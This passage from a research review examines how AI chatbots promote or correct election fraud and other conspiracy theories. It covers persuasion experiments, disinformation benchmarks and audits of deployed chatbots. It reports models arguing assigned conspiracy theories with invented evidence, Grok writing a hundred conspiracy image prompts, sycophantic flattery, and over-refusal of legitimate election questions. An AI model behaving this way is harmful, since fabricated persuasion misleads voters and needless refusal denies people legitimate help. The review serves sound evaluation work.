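Some people moved much further than others. Costello and colleagues pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which the model had argued its assigned side, and analysed them with a causal forest, a method that searches many characteristics at once for those that predict the size of the effect. They used it to estimate each person's "swing", the expected rise in belief after promotion plus the expected fall after correction. The average swing was 17.5 points (roughly 9 in each direction) in the least movable quarter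 of participants and 39.1 points (roughly 20 in each direction) in the most movable quarter.

Attitudes towards AI were the best predictors. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI, and 4.2 points smaller for frequent users of AI. These results are compatible, even though people who use AI a lot presumably tend to trust it, because the analysis considers both characteristics together. If two people trust AI equally, the one who uses it more has probably seen more of its mistakes. More educated people had a slightly smaller swing, by 1.6 points.

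A public campaign that persuaded people to trust chatbots more would therefore make corrections more effective, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest chatbot to mislead them. Experience with AI seems to make people somewhat harder to mislead, but also somewhat harder to correct.

The topic reliably predicted the swing, which was largest for the theory that the 11 September attacks were an inside job (38.7 points) and smallest for the theory of a cover-up at Area 51, a secret air base in Nevada (18.3 points). Party identification, social and economic conservatism, religion, race and age were not reliable predictors.

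These findings cover only undecided people, so they do not show that party is irrelevant to firm beliefs about 2020. On policy, political leaning may well matter. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, all four models moved opponents of a liberal policy towards it more than they moved its supporters away. Claude persuaded 26% of opponents and 12% of supporters. The researchers can't tell whether conservatives on their panel were easier to persuade, the models argued better for liberal positions, or the two issues happened to favour that side.

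Corrections seem to work better on people who are willing to reconsider their beliefs. Using data from the first of the 2024 experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase in open-minded thinking. The questionnaire measured this by asking, for example, whether what you believe matters more than the evidence against it. Participants answered about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have called themselves open-minded because they had just changed their minds. The conversation still reduced belief by about 12 points among people with low scores. In a later experiment, belief fell less among people who said the counterarguments they had heard before were weak.

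The results for gender are inconsistent, which is a reason not to read too much into such comparisons. Women moved 8.3 points further than men in that later experiment, and 4.1 points further after corrections in the pooled analysis of undecided people, but there was no such difference in three other experiments by the same team.

### Where truth has an advantage

When a model is free to lie, the average change in belief shows no sign that truth has an advantage, although there is a good argument that it should when both sides have an equally skilled advocate. A true conclusion has more evidence in its favour, and people generally find strong arguments more convincing than weak ones. But the margins of error in Studies 1 and 2 make an advantage for correction of more than four points unlikely, and in Study 4 Claude and Grok moved belief slightly further when they promoted a theory than when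 they corrected one.

Correction did better relative to promotion when the model had to be truthful, beating it by 6.4 points. Costello and colleagues also compared the two using only conversations in which the model promoted the theory, or would have if asked. Correction's advantage was then 3.1 points, with an uncertainty interval from almost zero to 6.1. About half of the advantage in that experiment therefore came from the model arguing against theories it was asked to promote, and the evidence that accurate arguments are intrinsically better at correcting than at promoting is weak.

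Corrections also hold up better when they are checked. In Study 4, both the correction group and the promotion group had the follow-up conversation about false claims. Belief fell back in the promotion group but stayed down in the correction group, even though the correcting models had been allowed to invent evidence. So a person who later checks what a chatbot told them should end up closer to the truth whichever side it argued. This would be more convincing if someone had also sent people who had just been corrected to a second model that argued for the theory.

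As already seen, correction also had an advantage in very large changes of mind and in what people said they would post. Surprisingly, it had the larger effect on posts even among people whose own belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing what might be false because it could damage their reputation.

All of this depends on the model having the facts. GPT-4o could follow the truth constraint because people had written about most of the theories for years, and it could separate the false claims from the true ones reasonably well. In the days after a vote, officials are still counting, and early reports of broken machines or missing ballots may be right, wrong or incomplete. An instruction to be accurate will probably not help a model that has no record of recent events, like the one that denied Charlie Kirk's murder.

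## Tests of whether models write election fraud narratives on request

Costello and colleagues needed more than a thousand participants to compare how four models promote conspiracy theories. Researchers who only want to know what a model will write can instead send it a list of requests for false or harmful political material and grade the replies. This method can't show whether anyone would believe the replies, but it is cheap enough to cover thousands of requests and can include subjects that would be unethical to test on people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group.

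### How the tests are built

The most detailed test on elections is DisElect, from the Alan Turing Institute in London. Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. It follows four stages of a disinformation campaign: writing a news article that makes a false claim, creating profiles for fake social media accounts, writing posts from those accounts that complain about the news, and writing replies that agree with the posts. Each stage has a template sentence with blanks for details such as a British town, a Member of Parliament (MP), a claim, and a left-wing or right-wing persona. The completed templates give 1,100 requests about voting rules (for example, that polling day has moved, or that a library card counts as voter ID) and 1,100 about MPs (for example, that one is under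 investigation for colluding with China). Another 50 requests are ordinary questions about elections, used to check whether a model is just avoiding the subject. None of the requests is for a story about a rigged count, so DisElect tests material close to an election fraud narrative rather than the narrative itself.

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, which tests conversations instead of single texts. Researchers instruct one model to persuade, and a second model plays a person who starts out rating the claim between 0 and 20 out of 100. A third model judges whether each of the first model's messages is an attempt to persuade. The test covers six groups of 100 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and one group consists of conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues used the same grader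 to calculate the compliance rates in their experiments.

The two tests sort replies in slightly different ways.

| What the model does | Label in DisElect | Label in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Writes what the user asked for | Comply | Attempt |
| Writes it and adds a warning | No separate label | No separate label |
| Openly declines | Refuse | Refusal |
| Stays neutral or argues the opposite | Soft-refuse | No attempt |
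| Produces something garbled | Incoherent | No separate label |

A reply with a warning would normally count as compliance, which seems right because the warning reaches the person who asked and not the eventual readers. Grouping neutral replies with replies that argue the opposite is less satisfactory. GPT-5.2's arguments against the theories it was supposed to promote lowered people's belief in them, which a neutral reply probably would not have done.

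Both teams had thousands of replies to grade, so they used language models as graders and checked a sample by hand. In a sample of 100, the DisElect grader was 96% accurate at recognising refusals and 86% accurate on the other labels. Kowal and colleagues' grader agreed with the majority of three human readers 84% of the time. Their sample left out obvious refusals and included extra borderline cases, so the grader is probably more accurate on ordinary replies. They also had five models grade the same GPT-4o conversations on the most harmful subjects, and the share counted as attempts ranged from 56% to 65%, so a gap of a few points between two models in a test like this means little.

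### What the models agreed to write

Early models complied with most requests for false content. Williams and colleagues describe a study in which Spitale and colleagues asked GPT-3 for false tweets on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, and got them in 80 of 102 attempts. In another, Brewster and Sadeghi asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard each to write 100 false narratives. ChatGPT wrote 98 and Bard wrote 80.

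DisElect found only a little more resistance among 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. On average, they openly refused 6.8% of the requests about voting rules and 12.4% of those about MPs. Only three models (Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro) refused more than a tenth of the requests in either set. Soft refusals were more common, at 21.4% and 17.5% respectively, but the five oldest models produced most of these and most of the garbled replies, probably because they were bad at the task.

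These figures somewhat overstate how readily the models complied with harmful requests. Judging by the templates, 200 of the 2,200 requests are only for the profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town, which is harmless by itself. One of the four claims about MPs is only that they approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks innocuous out of context. A model given one fragment at a time often has no grounds for refusing, and a real campaign could be made of such fragments.

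A year later, Kowal and colleagues found that guardrails against promoting conspiracy theories were still close to absent. Of the models they tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined to argue for any of the conspiracy theories. The models differed more on plainly harmful subjects such as murder and human trafficking. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade in about 30% of these cases, and GPT-4o in 59 of 100. Yet GPT-4o refused every time the researchers asked it for help carrying out the same acts. OpenAI had evidently trained it to recognise requests for help with a crime, and this training only partly carried over to arguments for committing one. An election fraud narrative is an argument, so guardrails designed around dangerous instructions could easily fail to block it.

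### Why the rate depends on the request

Of the models tested with DisElect, those that refused most often were much more likely to refuse when the request specified a right-wing persona than a left-wing one. They also refused more often to write about Labour MPs than Conservatives, and about women than men. Nobody has established why. The developers' training examples may have contained more right-wing disinformation and more abuse of women, in which case the models would refuse requests that resemble those examples even if the claims are no worse. Refusing one political side more often than the other gives people a reason to think the model is biased, which can also make its corrections less persuasive.

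The models also often differed in which requests they refused. For the voting requests, Williams and colleagues found that the campaign stage one model refused most did not predict which stage another would refuse. This would make sense if each developer's training covered a different, incomplete set of cases. If so, how a model handles one kind of request, such as news articles, is a poor guide to how it handles another.

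The language of a request also matters, though there is little evidence on this for election requests. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Bard avoided answering questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, lists language, location, subscription tier and the earlier conversation among the things that change a chatbot's answers in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. It also warns that repeating one of its audits weeks later will probably give different results, because developers keep adjusting their models and new reporting appears. A compliance rate is therefore of little use without the test date and exact product name.

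NewsGuard (2025) reported a 40% "fail rate" across 11 leading models in June 2025, on false claims that were circulating that month, including some about Moldova's coming elections. The company attributes failures partly to a shortage of reliable reporting on fast-moving events, which left chatbots unable to tell true from false. An earlier audit, which Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024) describes, found ten chatbots repeating false claims even in answer to neutral questions. These failures are mostly errors that a developer would fix with better sources, which would not stop a model from writing a fraud story on request. The fail rate is therefore not a measure of how often models comply with such requests.

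### A developer's own tests

Anthropic has tested its models for election misuse since 2023, according to its *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. Its *Election safeguards update* reports an April 2026 test that paired 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to get election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. Models were supposed to decline the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8%, which is about one mistake in 600. In longer exchanges that simulated influence operations, with fake personas and fabricated content, Opus 4.7 scored 94% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%.

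These scores are hard to reconcile with the 97% compliance of Claude Opus 4.6 in Study 4 by Costello and colleagues, a few months earlier. Opus 4.7 is a newer model, and Anthropic may have changed its training. Anthropic also based its test requests on the way people talk to Claude about elections, whereas few of the theories in Study 4 concerned elections. Anthropic designed the policy, the test and the training, so its models may do best on the cases its staff thought of. The two results are compatible if the guardrail works for recognisable election misinformation and much less well for conspiracy theories in general. Researchers could settle the question fairly easily by giving Opus 4.7 the instructions from Study 4, with claims about the 2020 election as the topic.

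System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, sometimes include a different sort of test. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* describes one from the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model tries to run a whole influence campaign by itself on simulated social media, against moderators and opposing accounts. One scenario is a voter suppression campaign posing as a grassroots movement. To measure the model's ability, Anthropic tested a version that lacked much of the training to refuse harmful requests. A high score would therefore not show whether the released model would agree to run such a campaign.

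### Fake images and documents before the 2026 midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that all six chatbots in one part of the study rejected false election claims when asked about them. But every image, video and audio generator the researchers tested produced convincing fakes. These included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box, an invented raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo on official-looking letterhead that reported millions of ineligible voters.

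The chatbots were stricter about writing image requests than the image tools were about producing pictures. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the Brennan Center study, said that all the major chatbots gave general help with making content convincing. Most refused, however, when the researchers asked for a hundred ready-made image requests supporting election conspiracy theories, because this would spread disinformation. Grok wrote all hundred. Its response included a warning that some might lead to civil unrest and a note that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. In later runs it omitted the note about disallowed activities but still wrote the requests.

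Between the spring and October, some of the image tools changed.

| Tool | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; its slower mode declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo without a label | Drew cartoons instead; its slower mode refused the memo outright |
| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | No visible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made one, with some garbled text |

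Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, retested six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. The title is stronger than the changes Ahmed describes, since two tools became laxer and one became stricter. OpenAI's change shows that a company can, within months, stop its tool from producing realistic fakes and still give the user a picture.

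Some tools complied only in part. When the Brennan Center asked a tool from the video company Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, the tool drew the scene with ordinary mail instead of ballots. Partial compliance like this doesn't fit a grading scheme whose only labels are compliance and refusal.

Someone who wants to make fakes can use whichever capable model refuses least. That model's refusal rate is therefore a better guide to the supply of such material than the average rate across models.

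### What makes a fraud narrative elaborate

A model can add details to a bare claim of fraud, such as named officials, a way for the false votes to enter the count, a document that seems to prove the fraud, and a reason the recount missed everything. The Brennan Center's fakes included some of these details. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added convincing details nobody had requested, including government seals and real officials.

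In a conversation, a model can also adapt the story to the listener's doubts. Costello and colleagues print an exchange in which standard GPT-4o argued that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. It backed the claim with invented evidence while the participant moved from vague worry to calls for action. The participant's belief rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after the correction at the end of the session. The exchange was chosen as a striking illustration, and the rise was far above average. The persuading models in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation often handled objections similarly, first agreeing with the listener's values and then using those values to argue for the conclusion.

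Such detail also gives fact-checkers more claims to test, since a named official can produce a work schedule and an agency can confirm that it never issued a memo.

None of the tests measures how elaborate a narrative is. Kowal and colleagues tried something similar by telling models to persuade at different strengths and asking the grader to identify the strength from the output. The grader could usually tell whether a model had tried to persuade, but it did no better than chance at identifying the strength on a 100-step scale. The tests therefore count a clumsy paragraph and a detailed dossier equally as compliance, and a model could become far more dangerous without its score changing.

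### Whether readers notice, and whether they believe it

The first experiments on written AI propaganda, several of which Williams and colleagues summarise, used models that now look primitive. Kreps and colleagues found that people considered news articles by GPT-2 at least as credible as human ones, and Goldstein and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3 could write persuasive text with little effort from its user. Spitale and colleagues found that 697 people were very slightly worse at recognising false tweets when GPT-3 had written them (a score of 0.89, against 0.92 for tweets by humans). Bashardoust and colleagues, however, found that readers judged AI-written fake news less accurate than fake news by humans. The results probably differ because of the model and the material, but even these old systems came close to human writers.

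Williams and colleagues then tested whether people could tell AI-written election disinformation from human-written disinformation, in three experiments with 2,340 British adults in total. Each participant read a mix of texts, half by one of the 13 models and half by humans, and marked each as human or AI. For nine of the models, participants judged the AI's texts to be human-written more than half the time. Llama 3's texts were judged human most often, at 62%, followed by Gemini 1.0 Pro's at 59%.

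The 50% mark is a weak standard, since people might call most texts human whoever wrote them. Stronger evidence is that two models' texts were judged human more often than texts written by people. The models did worse when local knowledge mattered. False news of a changed election date in London, shown to Londoners, passed as human 44% of the time on average, compared with 53% for left-wing complaints about an MP. Newer models were generally more convincing, and all the models tested are now more than two years old, so readers today should not expect a text's style to show whether a model wrote it.

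If promotion works like the corrections that Boissin and colleagues tested, where the speaker's label made no detectable difference, a human-seeming style adds little to the persuasive force of a single argument. It matters more for faking a crowd of indignant voters or getting a story past an editor. In October 2026, according to Ahmed, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them.

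### Legitimate requests that look the same

A model that refused every request to write about election fraud would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would also refuse legitimate ones. A novelist may need a character who believes the 2020 election was stolen, and a satirist may want a ridiculous memo from a ministry of vote-counting. Someone about to visit a relative might ask for the strongest version of what believers say. Others may want to write about real irregularities and investigations, like the FBI's in Fulton County. The standard correction experiment also starts with a model summarizing a person's conspiracy theory.

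Models that refused disinformation requests generally also refused some of DisElect's 50 harmless questions. But Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro answered all the harmless questions that the earlier Llama 2 and the smaller Gemma had sometimes refused.

Most people who ask about election fraud presumably mean no harm, so even a small error rate can lead a model to refuse many legitimate requests. Suppose that propagandists send 100 of every 10,000 such requests, and that a model refuses 95% of theirs and 5% of the others. It would refuse 95 requests from propagandists and 495 from people with good reasons for asking. These numbers are invented, but even if they are far off, a refusal rate should be reported with the share of legitimate requests the model helps with. Anthropic's paired test combines both measures in one score, although publishing them separately would be more useful.

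Even a paired test requires someone to decide in advance which requests are legitimate, and a request's wording often doesn't show whether it is. The same fake memo could be a film prop or be used to support a lie. OpenAI's cartoons are one reasonable answer, because they work for satire but are of little use to a forger. For text, a model can attribute the claims to the people who make them and add what courts and recounts found. That would suit the worried relative and most journalists, but a grader looking for the one-sided article the user requested would mark it as a soft refusal.

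## What deployed chatbots and their users have done

When a voter asks ChatGPT or Gemini about ballot fraud, normally nobody has told the chatbot to argue a side. Researchers test how chatbots answer such questions by running audits, in which they pose as voters, put the same questions to several chatbots and grade the replies.

### Questions from a curious voter

In November 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues audited seven chatbots for *Just Asking Questions* (2025): two versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Perplexity, and xAI's Grok-2 Mini in both its ordinary setting and a jokey "Fun Mode". They posed as someone "casually curious" who had come across a claim in the news. Some of their questions were neutral, while others assumed the theory was true, for example by asking why Trump and Elon Musk had got away with rigging the 2024 election.

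That claim was one of four recent theories in the audit. The others were that Democrats controlled Hurricane Milton, that Haitian immigrants were eating household pets, and that Trump had staged the July 2024 attempt on his life. The five older theories concerned chemtrails (harmful substances secretly sprayed from aircraft), the Kennedy assassination, the 11 September attacks, Barack Obama's birthplace and the Great Replacement.

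The researchers coded each reply for ten features, and a reply could have more than one. They counted facts against the theory and references to reliable sources as safeguards. They worried most about replies that treated the theory as equal to the accepted account, took no position, played down the theory's seriousness or encouraged the user to investigate further. The other four features were a description of the theory, avoidance of the question, empathy and disapproval.

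The chatbots generally identified conspiracy theories as such and gave facts against them. Perplexity did this most consistently and also pointed to reliable sources, while Copilot mostly failed to provide such sources. Grok was the exception, especially in Fun Mode. Asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that "where there's smoke, there could be fire" and never settled the question. On the 11 September attacks, Grok said it had debunked the inside-job theory and then listed websites that promote it. xAI removed the Fun Mode button the following month, though users could still turn the mode on by typing a request.

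Gemini answered 36 of the questions with a stock reply that it couldn't help with elections and politics and that the user could try Google Search. An earlier audit, *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), found that Gemini answered only 2% of election questions, while ChatGPT answered most of them but made mistakes, such as stating that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. Refusing to answer avoids such mistakes but also loses the chance to correct a false belief. Sending people to a search engine is not clearly safer. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results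 did worse.

Answers also varied by topic. Chatbots were firmest on 11 September, Obama's birthplace, chemtrails and Hurricane Milton, and less firm on claims that the shooting was staged and that the 2024 election was rigged. They were most permissive about the Kennedy assassination, where some questions are still open. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build guardrails selectively, with most attention to racism and national traumas. That may be right, but a model that only repeated the rebuttals in its sources would produce a similar pattern, since people have been rebutting the 11 September theories for more than 20 years. Gemini's refusals probably also explain part of the weak result on the 2024 election.

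The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of replies to leading questions and 73% of replies to neutral ones, so leading questions did not make them more agreeable.

### Fraud claims before the 2026 midterms

By 2026 the main products had become fairly reliable at rejecting familiar claims of election fraud. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June they asked each model five leading questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, on subjects such as non-citizen voting, drop boxes and voting machines. The models refuted the claim in the question in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English replies and 7 of 300 Spanish ones, and most of the remaining replies hedged.

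A language model graded these replies, and analysts who checked a 5% sample estimated its accuracy at 92% to 100%. The grader's errors could therefore outnumber the replies it marked as affirming a claim. The exact figures of 1% and 2% are unreliable for this reason, but affirmation was clearly rare.

The same researchers also asked practical questions about how to vote, which the models handled much less well. The table shows the English results.

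| Model | Accurate and complete answers on how to vote | Hedged answers to fraud claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 4% or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | 18% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | 4% or less |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | 4% or less |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 4% or less |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 22% |

Knowing the voting rules and rejecting false claims seem to be separate skills. Gemini was second best on the rules but hedged on nearly a fifth of the fraud claims, while Grok, Claude and DeepSeek were weaker on the rules but hedged less on the claims. One reason may be that the rules differ between states and keep changing, whereas fraud claims are much the same everywhere and journalists have already answered most of them. The share of answers on how to vote that were accurate and complete was 71% in English but 55% in Spanish, while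 the chatbots refuted false claims at nearly the same rate in both languages.

Other audits before the midterms found many practical errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Practical errors like these could encourage conspiracy theories. Someone whose ballot is rejected after they follow a chatbot's instructions may well suspect that an official cheated them, though none of these audits checked whether this happens.

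The models were firmest in refuting specific allegations about past elections and weakest on broad worries about voting machines, non-citizens or ballot harvesting (collecting other people's completed ballots). When asked about ballot harvesting in North Carolina, five of the six gave no refutation. Hedging may be reasonable there, because the state had to rerun a congressional election after an operative illegally handled absentee ballots in 2018. A scoring scheme that rewards flat refutation can penalise an answer that takes this history into account.

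The researchers call their results a best case. They asked each question once and reached every model except Meta's through a developer interface, so voters using the ordinary apps may get different answers.

### Pressing a chatbot until it agrees

Language models tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot that rejects a fraud claim at first might therefore agree with it after the user objects several times. The Brennan Center tested this in the study that also produced the fake images described earlier. According to Ahmed, the testers took false claims from the profiles and social media feeds of election deniers and put them to six chatbots. They posed as sympathisers and kept questioning the replies.

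No chatbot endorsed any of the claims. Norden told Hendrix this surprised him, because he had expected the models to agree with the testers. The chatbots flattered the testers, often praising their patriotism or sympathising with their suspicions, but then presented facts against the claim. This may be a good way to correct someone. Participants in the promotion experiments found the correcting model more adversarial than the promoting one, and starting from a shared concern about honest elections might make a correction seem less adversarial.

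This is encouraging evidence about political conspiracy theories in particular, but it comes from testers playing a role. A believer may confide for months in the same chatbot, which stores details from earlier chats and adapts to them. The Brennan Center did not simulate this, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn that longer conversations could make the answers worse. The claims were also old. A model has plenty of material to draw on when rebutting claims about rigged voting machines, but it might agree sooner with a rumour from that morning.

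The replies also contained many small errors. Half had an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. Claude, for example, correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single worker could rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

These figures are for whole replies, so they are not directly comparable with the much better result from the 2024 correction experiment, in which a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 individual claims true. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, a reply with 20 claims has about a one in three chance of containing an error, and one error can be enough for a determined believer to hold on to the belief.

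### Claims that are hours old

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that investigators linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers, and that NewsGuard asked chatbots almost 24 hours after the video appeared whether Talarico had faced such an accusation. Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim, and so did Google's AI Overview, which cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

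Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards the month before. Their products failed because of what researchers call a data void, a subject on which nobody has yet published anything reliable. Most of the available material was the fake video and posts about it. Chatbots had done well on foreign falsehoods in the August test by NPR and NewsGuard, but journalists had already had time to write about those.

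This was a personal smear, not a claim about vote counting, but a false report of ballots dumped overnight in one county would exploit the same gap. Norden is more optimistic, because fraud stories recycle a few themes, such as stuffed ballot boxes, untrustworthy mail votes and ballots that turn up after the polls close. A chatbot can answer a new story in general terms by explaining that nearly every vote in the country now leaves a paper record that officials can check. But it still can't answer the user's question, which is whether anything happened in that county last night.

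Chatbots do much worse in NewsGuard's regular tests than in audits of old fraud theories, possibly because NewsGuard uses false claims that are circulating at the time. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ten leading chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Official sources may not fill the gap. Many of the broken links the Brennan Center found pointed to pages of the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and Norden said a lot of them were broken because the Trump administration had taken the pages down. GPT-5.5 took about two thirds of its citations from government websites when asked about fraud claims, so its answers are accurate as long as those websites are. Norden had no answer to what chatbots should do if a federal agency publishes false claims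 about an election. A filter that accepts any source with a government address would let those claims through.

### Grok and chatbots with an agenda

Grok has the longest public record of trouble. *Elon Musk's Grok Spreads False Election Information* (Clapman, 2024) describes how, after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024, Grok told users of X, the social network it belongs to, that Kamala Harris could not replace him as the Democratic nominee. In August, five states sent Musk an open letter asking him to fix the chatbot, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). The false claim was an error about election rules, not a conspiracy theory, but anyone who believed it would have had reason to think Harris's candidacy illegitimate.

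In May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. It has since posted Grok's system prompts online, so outsiders can look for such changes.

Participants in a promotion experiment know that they are discussing a conspiracy theory, but a user who asks Grok about baseball and gets a claim about genocide has not chosen the subject. Because the claim was out of place, it was easy to notice, and news outlets quickly reported it. A prompt that biased only the answers to questions about elections would be harder to detect.

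In the June 2026 audit, Grok 4.3 hedged or affirmed very few fraud claims, sent users to reliable sources more than 90% of the time, and was the only model to refute the claim about North Carolina. A chatbot's reputation from two years ago is therefore a poor guide to what it says today. Its behaviour on one task also doesn't reliably predict its behaviour on another, since Grok was also the chatbot that wrote all hundred of the Brennan Center's image requests.

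FitzGerald and colleagues note a concern that conspiracy promoters will get round existing guardrails and build their own chatbots. The experiments suggest that this takes little skill, because a system prompt was enough to make most leading models argue for a conspiracy theory. The users would probably be people who already believe such theories, and the main danger for them is that a flattering chatbot will strengthen their beliefs or add new ones. The promotion experiments provide little evidence about this danger because they enrolled only undecided people.

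### Influence operations

OpenAI regularly reports on propagandists it has caught using ChatGPT. The operations it described in most detail in 2026 concerned subjects other than election fraud. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that wrote posts against American data centres. The Russian and Iranian operations that OpenAI exposed in October dealt mainly with Ukraine and the war between the United States and Iran. Some of the Russian activity also seemed meant to influence domestic politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

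OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, reports that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, so using a model to make posts easier to write doesn't guarantee that people will read them.

OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts (NPR, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026). The London-based site Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the reporters that Iranian operatives had invented.

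The Russian operation had the widest reach of any that OpenAI had come across, but AI-written text contributed little to that reach. The operatives claimed to have impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that honoured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news site covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then proposed an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. These reports are unreliable evidence of the operation's success because OpenAI found that the operatives had taken credit for events they did not cause.

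An election fraud narrative could spread the same way, from an invented reporter to a small news site and then to a politician who wants to believe it. Threat reports can't show how often this happens, because a company sees only the accounts it catches on its own service. It can't detect propagandists who run a downloadable model on their own computers.

### Asking a chatbot to check a post

People also use chatbots to correct each other. On X, users ask Grok whether a claim is true, and the Brennan Center took some of its test questions from exchanges like these. If the public version of Grok answers the way the tested version did, most people who ask about a well-known fraud claim will get a refutation.

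When the Brennan Center showed chatbots AI-generated fake election pictures, most failed to recognise the fakes, including some they had generated themselves. Norden said they sometimes invented a background story for a picture or named a real person as its photographer. In August 2026 a California law began to require companies to attach data on an image's origin and to offer free detection tools, but according to Ahmed the chatbots failed again in a later test. A chatbot that would reject a written claim of ballot stuffing may therefore confirm it when shown a fake picture of a man stuffing a drop box.

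It is not known whether any of these replies changed what people believe. An audit records what a chatbot writes to a tester, who has no belief to change. The 850,000 views of the Talarico video don't measure belief either, since some viewers will have laughed at it or scrolled past. The people who ask a chatbot about a fraud claim may also be unusual. Some will already doubt the claim, and others may just want points to use in an argument.

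In the experiments, a single message tailored to a person's own reasons lowered belief much more than a general fact sheet did. Someone who tells a chatbot why they distrust the vote count and reads its answer is probably in much the same position as the people who got the tailored message. But a public reply to a post addresses what the post says, so for other readers it is closer to a fact sheet and will probably change few of their minds, even if it is entirely accurate.

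## How many people each effect reaches

The total effect of corrections, or of promotions, is the effect per conversation multiplied by the number of conversations. A conversation that lowers belief by 12 points changes little in a country where hardly anyone has such a conversation. Researchers know much less about how many of these conversations take place than about the effect of each one.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

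Survey estimates vary considerably with the question asked. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports an October survey by the Pew Research Center in which 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. Most of them wanted information about candidates or issues, and fact-checking was also common. In a May poll described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of registered voters said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 56% of adults never used chatbots to learn about politics, so up to 44% did at least occasionally.

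The share of people who get news from chatbots is also small but growing. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people globally use chatbots for news weekly, up from 7%, but only 1% call AI their main source.

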